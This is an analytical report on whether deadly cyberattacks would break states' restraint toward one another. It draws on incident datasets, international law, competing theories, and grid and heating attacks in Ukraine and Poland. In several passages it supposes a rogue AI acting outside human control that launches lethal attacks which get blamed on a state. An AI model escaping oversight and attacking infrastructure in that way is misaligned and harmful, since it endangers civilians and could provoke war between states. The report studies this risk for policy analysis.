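# Whether Deadly or Destructive Cyberattacks Would End Restraint Between States, and What Changes if a Rogue AI Is the Attacker

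## What restraint in cyber conflict means and what counts as a lethal effect

States have been hacking one another for at least a quarter of a century. Most of this hacking is spying, but some of it knocks a bank or a ministry offline for a day, and a small part aims to wreck something. A government that is attacked can protest, expel diplomats, indict the hackers, impose sanctions, hack back or launch airstrikes. Governments nearly always respond mildly or do nothing that outsiders can see, and they rarely use force. This tendency is called the restraint pattern. The term describes what governments have done so far. Scholars dispute why governments have shown restraint and whether they would continue to if cyberattacks began killing people.

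Escalation is the opposite of restraint. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) defines it as a meaningful increase in the nature or intensity of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side regards as critical. A state can escalate by doing more of the same or by using a different kind of weapon. The strategist Bernard Brodie called the line between kinds of weapon a firebreak. Governments may hesitate to cross a firebreak, for example by answering malware with a missile, even when the harm on either side of it is the same.

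### The count behind the claim

The best-known evidence for restraint is a dataset that two political scientists, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, began coding in 2010. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014), their first published count, found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals. They and their colleagues have since expanded the data several times as the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset ("dyadic" because each entry concerns a pair of states). Version 2.0 covers 2000 to 2020. The team's announcement of it, *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, published by the Modern War Institute, reported 433 incidents. The journal article that followed, *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023), reported 429.

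Those numbers look small because the entry rules are strict. According to *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness, 2018), the two states must be rivals with a history of hostility, and a government must have launched or approved the intrusion. The target must be a government body or something close to national security, such as a power grid, a defence contractor or a major news organisation. At least two verifiable sources, typically an intelligence report or a security firm's forensic study, must attribute the intrusion to a state with some confidence. One entry can also cover an operation involving thousands of separate intrusions.

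The coders score each incident's severity from one, for only probing a network, to ten, for massive death as a direct result of the incident. In version 2.0, according to the Modern War Institute article, 61 percent of incidents were espionage, 28 percent were simple disruptions and 10.7 percent were attempts to degrade or destroy something. The coders scored 115 incidents at four, a few at five or six, and none at the higher levels, which are the ones that involve deaths.

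*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, examines how victims responded to cyber operations, using an earlier version of the data that covered 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. Only 89 of them, about a third, drew a cyber reply from the victim within a year, and 54 of those replies were low-level, such as defacing websites. The paper's appendix compares the severity of each operation with the severity of the reply. Of the fifteen operations that scored five or six for severity, nine drew no cyber reply and six drew replies milder than the original attack. So within the range that the data cover, more harmful attacks did not bring harsher cyber replies. However, fifteen cases is a small sample, and nobody had died in any of them.

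The same appendix fits less well with the paper's statement that replies rarely raise the severity. It tabulates 88 replies, one fewer than the text reports, and 30 of them scored higher than the operation they answered. Twenty of those 30 followed operations rated one or two, which leave little room for a milder reply. Restraint in this dataset therefore means that exchanges stay low on the severity scale, even though some replies are more severe than the operations they answer.

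These figures count only cyber replies, so a missile strike would not appear among them. Borghard and Lonergan could find only two military replies: the American drone campaign of 2015 against the Islamic State and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas's cyber operatives in 2019. Both hit non-state groups with little capacity to escalate, so neither shows one state using force against another over a hack. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), a survey of the debate, reports the optimists' contention that no cyberattack had yet warranted a reply with physical weapons. It also warns that states are getting closer to causing death and major destruction outside wartime.

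The count omits covert operations that nobody discovered and attempts that failed. The dataset also excludes crime and most non-state activity. By comparison, the *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* from EuRepoC, a European research repository with a wider scope, holds 3,416 incidents for 2000 to 2024. The term "escalation" is also imprecise in this literature. According to *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026), researchers rarely measure it with transparent rules and often use incident counts or severity scores instead.

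These exclusions can keep lethal attacks out of the dataset. A criminal gang's attack that locks up a hospital's computers is left out, even if patients die. An attack by an AI system acting on nobody's orders would also be left out, unless two credible sources wrongly blamed a government, in which case it would be recorded as an attack by that state.

### From lost data to dead people

The common remark that "cyberattacks do not kill" can mean several things, so it helps to lay out the effects of an intrusion on a scale, with an example for each step.

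1. Data loss. An intruder steals or erases information. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management that came to light in 2015, China took the personal records of over 20 million federal employees and contractors, by the account of Valeriano and Maness.
2. Interrupted service. A system stops working for a time and then comes back. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia answered with economic threats and denial-of-service attacks, as the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* recounts. Such attacks flood a site with traffic until it becomes unreachable; these ones hit Turkish state banks and government websites.
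3. Damaged equipment. Malicious code makes machinery harm itself. The Stuxnet malware spread to computers around the world but did its destructive work only on the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant.
4. Indirect death. The intrusion delays or degrades a service, and that contributes to someone's death. In 2025 King's College Hospital in London said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to the death of a patient during the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, its laboratory provider. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)
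5. Direct death. What the hacked machine does kills someone. The example here has to be hypothetical: an intruder disables the safety instrumented system of a chemical plant, the separate controller that shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous, and the plant explodes.

Attacks on machinery have to reach operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. Borghard and Lonergan note that these computers are usually harder to get into than office networks, because many have no connection to the internet and run unusual, customised software. A physical effect is any change that an intrusion causes in the material world, from a brief power cut to a wrecked turbine. The steps do not always run in order of harm, since a week without electricity in January could hurt far more people than a broken centrifuge.

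The dataset supports the remark for the years 2000 to 2020 if it means that no state's cyberattack on a rival has directly caused a death. The evidence is much weaker if it means that nobody has died as a consequence of a cyberattack, partly because few people have been counting such deaths. The CyberPeace Institute's *Expert Meeting Harms Methodology* (2023) observes that efforts to measure the impact of attacks have concentrated on the systems and organisations that the attackers targeted. Such measurements do not count a patient who dies because an encrypted server disrupted care elsewhere in the hospital.

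The difference also affects how a government would react. When an explosion kills people, the time, place and victims are known. Whether an attack indirectly caused a death is open to dispute, because the patient was already ill and the test was one factor among several. The finding may also arrive a year later, when the crisis has passed. A government's mild reaction to indirect deaths is therefore not good evidence of how it would react to direct ones.

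### What the law allows a victim to do

International law has its own thresholds, based on harm. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Most lawyers read these as two different levels, where only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks and only an armed attack entitles the victim to respond with force. The International Court of Justice drew that distinction in 1986, in Nicaragua v. United States, and said that it depended on "scale and effects". The United States has long held instead that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence.

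The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies this test to cyber operations. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, and it is influential but not legally binding. It treats a cyber operation as a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Lawyers would therefore ask the same questions about malware that opened a dam's gates and drowned a village as they would about a bomb that broke the dam's wall. For less obvious cases, the manual lists factors to consider, including how severe the consequences are, how quickly and directly they follow, and how deeply a state was involved.

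The experts agreed that an operation crosses the higher threshold, and is an armed attack, if it kills or seriously injures a number of people or significantly damages property. They agreed that espionage, data theft and short interruptions of non-essential services do not qualify. They disagreed about cases in between, including Stuxnet. Indirect deaths can count because the manual considers foreseeable consequences, such as people falling ill and dying from drinking the water after an attack on a purification plant. By that reasoning, foreseeable deaths from shutting down a large hospital would also count, even though the computers themselves hurt no one.

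Article 5 of NATO's treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. At the 2014 Wales summit, the allies declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke it, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that a series of malicious cyber activities might together amount to an armed attack. They have never published a threshold for deaths or damage, and the vagueness is probably deliberate.

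A state with the right to self-defence doesn't have to use it, and any force it does use must be necessary and proportionate. Article 5 commits each ally only to "such action as it deems necessary". After destructive Iranian cyber operations in 2022, for example, Albania's government weighed invoking Article 5, according to the Modern War Institute article, and then banned Iranian diplomats from the country.

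The retaliation threshold is the combination of harm and confidence about the culprit at which a government chooses to strike back. It is separate from the point at which the law permits force. A government may hold back out of caution long after its lawyers have cleared a response, or strike in anger before they have.

### Knowing who did it

Investigators establish who carried out an intrusion, a process called attribution, by looking at traces of language in the code, tools and techniques they have seen before, and who had a motive. Valeriano and Maness think that people often overstate how hard this is. Yet their own coders wait at least a calendar year before entering an incident in their dataset, to be sure of the sources, the attacker and the target. A government facing public anger over the deaths of its citizens is unlikely to wait that long.

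Misattribution is blaming an intrusion on an actor that did not carry it out. The usual worry is that a state will be blamed for an intrusion by another state or a criminal gang. The attacker could also be a rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside the control of its developer, its operator and any state. In that case, the habit of asking which government had a motive may be a poor way to identify the attacker.

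The central question is whether states have shown restraint only because past cyberattacks did little harm. If so, the first intrusion to cause many direct deaths could draw a far harsher response than any on record, and much would depend on whether the victim identified the right culprit. If a rogue AI caused the deaths and investigators blamed a state, that state would face retaliation for an attack it had neither ordered nor known about. If restraint has other causes too, the same mistake might end with the expulsion of diplomats, as Albania's dispute with Iran did.

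## Three views of what deaths would do to restraint

Nobody has yet seen how a government responds when another state's hackers directly kill its citizens. Predictions differ because people explain today's restraint in different ways. The harm view is that governments have held back because hacking has done little harm, so deaths would end the restraint. The method view is that governments hold back because the weapon is a computer, so they would respond more mildly to a death by hacking than to the same death by missile. The situation view is that the response would depend mostly on how close the two states already were to war.

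An end to restraint need not mean war, since governments sometimes choose not to strike back even when ordinary weapons kill their people. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, and South Korea cut off most trade with the North but did not strike back. It is therefore fair to compare a government's response to a death by hacking with its response to the same death by ordinary weapons. On the harm view, a government would treat the two alike. On the method view, it would treat the hack more leniently. On the situation view, the choice of weapon would matter less than whether the attack came in a quiet year or in the middle of a crisis.

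### Restraint because the harm is low

According to the harm view, leaders use force when they have suffered something bad enough to justify the risk. Cyberattacks have mostly done temporary damage, so leaders have rarely had such a reason. A deadly attack would give them one, and angry citizens would make it hard to do nothing. If this view is right, governments' restraint after minor attacks is a poor guide to how they would respond to a grave one.

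Most of the evidence for low harm comes from Borghard and Lonergan. When they wrote in 2019, reportedly no one had died as a direct result of a cyberattack in more than 30 years of recorded operations. They doubt that even the usual worst case, a long blackout, would kill many people by the standards of war. They compare it to Hurricane Sandy, which cut off power to more than 8.5 million people in the United States in October 2012, in some places for weeks or months. The storm killed 159 people there, and the National Hurricane Center attributed about 50 of those deaths to long power cuts in cold weather, which led to hypothermia, falls in the dark and carbon monoxide poisoning from badly placed generators. A blackout of the same size caused by hackers might kill about as many people as those power cuts did, which is fewer than even a limited military operation can kill.

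Financial losses have not led states to use force either. No government treated the 2017 NotPetya malware attack as an act of war, although the CIA traced it to the Russian military and it cost an estimated $10 billion worldwide, including about $300 million each at the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx.

Low harm is only part of Borghard and Lonergan's explanation, however. They also say that hacking back is hard. A government may not have access to a suitable target when it wants to respond, because access takes long preparation and can be lost when the other side updates its software. General Paul Nakasone, who then ran US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely last six months. A tool that works may still do only limited, reversible damage. Once it is used, the target can study it and block it, and the government that used it may lose a source of intelligence.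 The remaining option is physical force, but a missile strike looks disproportionate when the original attack only damaged some computers.

Deaths would make hacking back no easier, but they would remove the main reason for not using missiles. A furious government might then have aircraft ready to use but no malware ready. Borghard and Lonergan warn that a state with high stakes and no adequate cyber reply may turn to physical force. They expect this to be rare, because a single incident would seldom do enough damage. But they also observe that hacking has "not yet" produced the kind of violence that would cause a "visceral public reaction" and push leaders to escalate, which leaves open what would happen if it did.

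American officials often talk as though they hold the harm view. Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, discussed Iran at a George Washington University webinar in August 2025. According to the host's summary, the Program on Extremism's *Inside the Cyber Battlefield* (2025), he warned that a cyberattack that killed people or impaired military command systems could trigger a "kinetic" response (one with physical weapons). He also called destructive attacks a red line that Iran had not yet crossed directly. In 2026, after war with Iran had begun, The National quoted him as saying that using cyber weapons on infrastructure means "destroying information that a sovereign nation depends on", and "that tends to be a red line". The R Street Institute's *Why Vladimir Putin Wants A Deal to Prevent 'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* reports that Tatyana Bolton, a former policy lead at the US cybersecurity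 agency CISA, expected the line to be loss of life or "significant physical destruction".

Mike Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency, explained American passivity in the same way at a conference in March 2026. "We haven't had thousands die," he said, and he argued that no attack had yet caused enough pain to change the calculation (CyberScoop, *Former NSA chiefs worry American offensive edge in cybersecurity is slipping*, 2026).

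These officials disagree on where the line is. Leatherman's covers destroyed information even if nobody dies, while Rogers was talking about thousands of dead. Officials also have a reason to sound firm, because a warning may deter an attacker whether or not anyone would carry it out. Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026) reports that Rogers wants Congress to write down thresholds based on the cost of damage, the time needed for repairs and loss of life, which suggests that the United States has no settled rule.

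The main problem with the harm view is that the record gives it only weak support. When rivals hack back, their replies tend to match the severity of the original attack, according to the Cato Institute paper by Valeriano and Jensen. But most operations drew no cyber reply, the few most harmful ones drew a milder reply or none, and a loss of $10 billion led to no missile strikes. Anyone who expects deaths to lead to force has to explain why such costly attacks have not. The best answer is that the response doesn't grow steadily with the harm. Killing is a different kind of harm from the loss of money and machines, which companies can replace, so governments may do little until the first deaths and a great deal afterwards. Terrorism is a fair precedent, since it kills few people compared with war but has still led governments into military campaigns.

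That reply is plausible, but the change in behaviour would lie entirely outside the data, so the data can't show whether it would come at one death or at a thousand. Borghard and Lonergan also caution that a sharp distinction between harming people and causing less tangible damage may hold only for certain types of state.

### Restraint because the weapon is a computer

Suppose malware wrecks a power station and kills ten workers, and a missile does the same at another station. On the method view, the government would respond more mildly to the malware.

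The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published the best-known version of this idea in 2019, based on surveys of Americans. According to Jason Healey and Robert Jervis's summary in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, the public sees a cyberattack as different in kind from a conventional attack of the same size and is more reluctant to escalate over it. Kreps and Schneider concluded that this attitude reinforces a firebreak between hacking and physical force.

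The argument for a firebreak, which does not depend on surveys, is that two enemies can keep to a limit most easily when both can tell, without negotiating, whether someone has crossed it. Everyone can tell a missile from malware, so the line between them is easier to keep than a limit on damage, which nobody can define exactly. A government that answers hacking with bombing gives up that line and cannot be sure that the other side will respect the next one, so its leaders hesitate even when the hack has hurt them badly. Similarly, governments would treat the use of a very small nuclear bomb as a far more serious step than a large conventional raid, even though the bomb might do less damage.

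Deniability is a second argument for the method view. Hackers route their attacks through machines in other countries, and governments hire proxies whose actions they can disown. The victim needs time to establish who was responsible, and then has to decide whether to reveal secret intelligence to convince its allies and public. Borghard and Lonergan think these delays let the pressure of a crisis ease. Deniability can also help a victim that would rather not fight. A president can avoid looking as though he is backing down by saying that the investigation is continuing, an excuse he would not have if radar had tracked a missile from its launch site.

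Restraint may also rest partly on custom. The scholar Joshua Rovner has argued that states treat cyber competition largely as an intelligence contest, which has different rules from a military one. Spies expect to catch other spies and to lose some of their own, and governments rarely go to war over it. It is much less clear whether they would tolerate an intelligence operation that killed civilians. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think rivals have tacitly agreed to keep what they do in cyberspace below the level of armed attack. A hack that killed many people would therefore fall outside the agreement that is supposed to keep the peace.

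Method and harm are hard to separate in real decisions. In June 2019, after Iran had attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes at the last minute and instead approved non-lethal disruption of Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond violently. Both governments seem to have regarded hacking as the safer kind of act, but the harm view explains Trump's choice just as well. Healey and Jervis report that he was worried about the effect of causing perhaps 150 casualties, and the hack caused none.

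Critics of the method view often test it on an extreme case. In the R Street Institute's *Biden Warns a 'Real Shooting War' Could Come From Cyber Breach*, Paul Rosenzweig, a fellow at the Washington think tank, imagined a Russian military unit destroying the Hoover Dam by hacking. Americans, he said, would see this "as no different than had they used a missile". The legal test leads to the same conclusion. A defender of the firebreak can accept the example and still hold that the method matters when ten people die rather than ten thousand. But this concedes that the firebreak weakens as the death toll rises, and nobody knows how fast.

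Deniability would probably weaken as well. A government whose citizens had died would assign more investigators and face stronger demands to name the attacker. If it took a month to become confident who was responsible, tempers would have cooled, but it would still have to decide how to respond.

Healey and Jervis object on different grounds. They accept the survey findings but consider them alarming. If Americans would not take a surprise cyberattack too seriously even when it caused death and destruction, a rival might decide that it could get away with one. They call such an attack a potshot. The firebreak that keeps the victim from escalating would then encourage attacks. Their argument that the firebreak is dangerous assumes that it exists. One could reply that no attacker can count on leniency in advance, so the temptation is weaker than it looks. Still, the firebreak probably wouldn't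 last long if it led to repeated deadly attacks.

### Restraint because times were calm

Healey and Jervis normally side with the pessimists about cyber conflict, but they accept that hacking has not led to war and that there are good theories about why. They doubt this will last. States mostly learned to hack one another after 1991, when the major powers were avoiding any armed conflict with each other. In a draft paper with Jack Snyder, Healey suggested that restraint in cyberspace may simply have carried over from that period. If so, a more dangerous world would bring less restraint even if the weapons and the harm stayed the same.

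They describe four mechanisms, which operate under different conditions. The mechanism that calms disputes is Pressure Release. When relations are fairly stable, or when both sides badly want to limit a dispute, a leader under pressure to act can order a hack instead of an airstrike. The other side can ignore it or hack back, and either way the dispute tends to settle down, as it did between the United States and Iran in June 2019. This works because the hack hurts nobody, so an attack that killed people could not serve the same purpose.

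A Spark is a hack that starts a crisis by itself. A hack that killed people in an otherwise quiet year would be one. Healey and Jervis think competition inside cyberspace has been intensifying for decades, citing the growth of American forces as one sign. The Defense Department's central cyber force had no troops in 1988, 25 in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Rivals see one another's preparations as threats and respond with more of their own. Eventually a government that has gone unpunished for earlier hacks may try something reckless, or an operation may spread further than its makers intended. North Korea's WannaCry ransomware and Russia's NotPetya both surprised the governments behind them.

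Under the mechanism called Pull Out the Big Guns, the crisis begins outside cyberspace, for example in a dispute over territory. Governments that fear a war are more willing to use cyber tools they had been saving and to accept the chance that something goes wrong. Their opponents, facing riskier attacks, feel less restraint about responding harshly, including with military force. During such a crisis, a cyberattack that kills ten people could lead to airstrikes instead of the sanctions it would lead to in calmer times.

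In the Escalation Inversion, the same qualities that let hacking relieve tension between states encourage leaders to use it early once war seems likely. A hack looks non-lethal and reversible, so it seems a low-risk opening move. Cyber tools also go out of date quickly, so leaders who wait may lose the chance to use them. And each side worries that the other will blind its satellites or disrupt its command systems first. Healey and Jervis compare the danger to the mobilisation timetables of 1914. They think leaders' belief that a surprise cyberattack could be decisive is enough to create this danger, even if the belief is wrong.

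Israel's air strike on a Hamas cyber unit in May 2019 is the main publicly known case of a state answering hacking with physical force, and it fits this view better than the others. The Israeli military said it had stopped a hacking attempt by Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that then governed Gaza, and had bombed the building where the hackers worked. Israel gave a warning first, and the building was empty when it was hit. The hack had killed no one and, by Israel's account, had failed, so the harm it did cannot explain the response. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rocket fire and air strikes at the time, so Israel had no firebreak left to protect.

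The strike shows that a hack can lead to a bombing even if it kills no one. It is much weaker evidence of how two states would behave in peacetime, because Hamas could do little in reply beyond what it was already doing, and the building may have been one more target in a round of fighting that would have happened without the hack.

Nakasone's remarks on the same 2026 panel as Rogers also support the situation view. When asked about the threshold for a military response to a cyberattack, he answered "whatever the President says it is", according to Broadband Breakfast. He wants presidents to keep that freedom because published red lines would show adversaries how far they could safely go. This is more policy advice than prediction, but if presidents follow it, the response to a deadly hack will depend a good deal on who is in office and what else is happening at the time.

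Healey and Singh (2025) updated the argument in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*. They sort the pressures on a government into dampeners, which calm a dispute, and amplifiers, which make it worse. The dampeners include fear of retaliation for an operation that turns deadly. Secrecy is an amplifier because an attack that looks unprovoked may be a proportionate response to an earlier operation that only a few officials know about. They think Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine shows that some dampeners work only in certain situations, since states sometimes "just want to hurt". They decline to predict which pressures will prevail.

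That modesty exposes the view to the complaint that it can explain any outcome, because a mild response can be taken as proof that relations were calm and a harsh one as proof of a crisis. But the view does make a testable prediction that similar deaths from similar weapons should bring a harsher response when two states are already close to fighting. If the response were the same in quiet years and in crises, the situation view would be wrong. Healey and Singh also propose measuring how large a reaction is compared with what provoked it, which would give researchers something to track over time. For this to be useful, though, researchers would have to judge whether there was a crisis before knowing how the government responded.

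The views overlap. Borghard and Lonergan accept that escalation becomes more likely when the stakes are high, and Healey and Jervis accept that non-lethal effects help to keep the peace. They disagree mostly about how much each cause matters.

### Four points that divide the views

Deaths from hacking may be rare because governments avoid causing them or because they are difficult to cause. There is evidence for both explanations. According to the Cato Institute paper, a secret directive that President Obama issued in October 2012 required careful vetting of offensive operations and sought to keep their effects non-lethal and limited. President Trump gave the military more freedom in 2018. But the machinery whose failure could kill people is also usually hard to reach. If governments have been choosing not to kill, they presumably expect a deadly attack to have consequences, which favours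 the harm view. If they have mostly been unable to kill, the lack of deaths is weak evidence of how much anyone fears retaliation, and it may end as attackers become more skilful.

Whether the harm view has been tested depends on whether indirect deaths count. If a patient who dies because a hospital's computers are down is a victim of the attack, states may already have shown restraint after some deaths, which would weaken the harm view. If only direct deaths count, the view is still untested. Officials have not settled which deaths count. Rogers wanted his list of minimum triggers to include loss of life and also "loss of infrastructure associated with health and well being", according to *Only Trump decides when cyberwar turns into real war* (2026), a report on the panel. The loss of a hospital would seem to qualify under that wording even if no one could prove that a particular patient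 had died because of the attack.

The harm and method views disagree most about whether victims respond to the harm they suffered or to how it was inflicted. Hackers and bombers have almost never done the same damage to the same country, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments, and the results are mixed. For instance, Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, found that threats deterred war-game players from cyberattacks about as well as from conventional ones, but that players made such threats far less often over cyberattacks.

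All three explanations concern governments dealing with other governments, and it is unclear whether victims would show the same restraint toward an attacker that is not a state. The two known military responses to hacking both hit non-state groups, perhaps because victims feel freer to strike an enemy that can do little in return. A criminal gang or a rogue AI would also have no tacit bargain with anyone and might not fear the retaliation that makes governments careful. But a victim that mistakenly blamed a state would respond with whatever restraint it still shows toward states.

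## Power cuts caused or attempted by hacking in Ukraine, Poland and Venezuela

No public record links a death to a power cut caused by hackers. Attackers may have chosen to limit the damage or found lasting damage too hard to cause, and only the first would favour the harm view. Their victims may also have been lucky, which would be the least reassuring explanation because future victims might not be.

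Blackouts kill people mainly when they last a long time, as the one caused by Hurricane Sandy did. How long an outage lasts therefore matters at least as much as how many people lose power, and an attacker's efforts to slow repairs are a good clue to how much harm they wanted to cause.

### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers took control of the computers that run the grid at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and remotely opened circuit breakers. The attacks began within 30 minutes of one another. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems. At Kyivoblenergo, which supplies the region around Kyiv, the attackers disconnected 30 substations for three hours from about 3:35 p.m., according to *Analysis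 of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, a North American industry body, and SANS, an American cybersecurity training institute.

The attackers also tried to make the blackout last. They wiped computers, ruined devices that carried signals to the substations, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. At one company they flooded the call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025) explains that the interference with phones and backup power also made it hard for the people restoring the grid to communicate.

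Engineers worked around this by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. SANS reported that service was back everywhere within three to six hours, but warned that companies more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. The companies were still operating under constraints two months later, when ICS-CERT published its alert.

E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached a small share of the country's consumers. Even if all 225,000 customers had lost power for the full six hours, the total would have been 1.35 million customer-hours. A blackout on the scale of Hurricane Sandy's, with 8.5 million customers cut off, would reach that total in about ten minutes. Few deaths were therefore to be expected in Ukraine, but the attackers had clearly wanted a longer blackout.

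A year later, around midnight on 17 December 2016, a second attack hit Ukrenergo, the company that runs the national transmission grid. C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) reports that power was back by 1:05 a.m., just over an hour later, and that Ukrenergo's engineers had to consider both equipment failure and another cyberattack. A set of university lecture notes, OT Security Notes' *Industroyer* (2026), puts the loss at about 200 megawatts, or roughly a fifth of Kyiv's consumption.

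Hackers opened the breakers themselves in Ukraine in 2015, but in 2016 they left much of that work to malware that researchers call Industroyer or Crashoverride. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first publicly known malware built to attack a power grid, but calls its direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what it could have done.

In 2019 the American industrial security firm Dragos argued that the attackers who caused Ukraine's 2016 blackout had also meant to damage its transmission equipment. The malware opened breakers to cut the power and deleted files to slow the recovery. It also tried to disable protective relays, devices that cut off a power line when the current becomes dangerous. Joe Slowik, the Dragos researcher who reassessed the attack, thinks the attackers expected engineers to turn the power back on quickly, as they had in 2015, but this time with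 no protection on the lines. A surge could then have damaged the equipment, and the outage might have lasted for months.

The plan failed because of errors in the code meant to disable the relays, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. The attackers also targeted hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended.

Investigators found the code that targeted the relays, so the attempt to disable them is well established. Slowik inferred its purpose from the order of the steps, and a cruder aim, such as adding to the confusion, is possible. Dragos also concedes that other safeguards in the grid might have prevented the damage even if the code had worked. Trying to burn out transformers is not the same as trying to kill people, but anyone who plans a months-long blackout in Kyiv beginning in December has to expect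 that some people will die of cold. If Slowik is right, the attackers either accepted this or did not think about it, and it was partly luck that a programming mistake stopped them.

### Ukraine since the full-scale invasion

Hackers kept trying to cut Ukraine's power after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That April, Ukraine's computer emergency team and the Slovak security firm ESET announced that they had stopped an attempt using a new version of Industroyer. A Ukrainian official said that about two million people would have lost electricity if it had worked. In October 2022 hackers did cause an outage, on a day when Russian missiles were hitting infrastructure across the country. The security firm Mandiant disclosed the outage a year later and blamed Sandworm, the name that security firms use for a hacking unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Mandiant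 did not say how many customers lost power or for how long. The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* (2024) recounts that, according to Ukraine's computer emergency team, the same unit targeted nearly 20 Ukrainian energy facilities in the spring of 2024, possibly to add to the effect of missile and drone strikes.

The attack that came closest to endangering lives hit Lvivteploenergo, a heating company in the western city of Lviv, in January 2024. Intruders made its controllers report that cold water was hot, so the system pumped it to people's homes unheated. They had also altered the controllers so that staff could not see what was happening (SecurityWeek). Dragos, which discovered the FrostyGoop malware, thinks it was "likely" used in the attack (*How to Protect Against FrostyGoop*).

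Accounts of the scale differ. Ukraine's security service told The Record that more than 600 households lost heating and hot water and that the company quickly restored both. Dragos counts more than 600 apartment buildings and says that repairs took almost two days, in sub-zero temperatures. The gap is large, since one building can hold dozens of flats. It is also odd, because Dragos got its details from a centre within the same security service. Local media reported at the time that the disruption affected residents of Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people, which fits the count of buildings better.

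Two days without heating in freezing weather could kill a frail person, and such a death would be easy to miss. The attackers could perhaps have done worse, because they did not try to destroy the controllers. They may have chosen to limit the harm, but they may equally have wanted to keep a tool secret or lacked the means. Dragos did not name a culprit, although it noted connections to the company's network from internet addresses in Moscow.

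### Poland, 29 December 2025

The Polish attack is the best evidence of what hackers will try against a country that is not at war. On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants. The larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

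At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that link each site to the grid operator. The operator could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating. At two sites the attackers also disabled protective relays. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation. But losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilized the Polish grid, because they supplied too little of its power.

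The attack on the larger heat plant took much longer to prepare. Intruders were inside its network between March and July 2025 and studied its industrial control systems closely. Someone with similar interests got in late in the year, but CERT Polska could not confirm that it was the same group. On 29 December the attackers launched a wiper, malware that destroys files, across the plant's computers. Security software stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started, after it touched decoy files placed there as an alarm. The attackers tried again that day with a slightly changed version, which also failed. According to The Hacker News, CERT Polska judged that they had intended to cut off customers' heat.

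CERT Polska gave a full account of the attack on the second plant only in August 2026, although the prime minister had said in January that two plants were hit (The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant Controls via Private Cellular Network* (2026)). At this plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, the attackers did stop machinery. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they entered through a wind farm and crossed a private mobile network that the grid operator used to reach remote equipment. They spent a week studying the plant. At about 7:00 a.m. on 29 December they halted the controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. At about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, the operators began resetting the controllers and reloading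 them from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the second plant that week, and the company first assumed that one of them had caused the stoppage by mistake. It told CERT Polska only to keep it informed. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it already knew about the others. If the second plant had been the only target, the stoppage might well have been recorded as an accident and left out of any count of cyberattacks.

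It is unclear how far the attackers wanted to go. As far as investigators could establish, the attackers stopped the turbine but did not try to make it damage itself, which might suggest some restraint. But resetting the controllers had wiped their logs, and the attackers had disabled the device they came in through. CERT Polska also found that they had connected to equipment that regulates motor speed, but could not tell what they did there.

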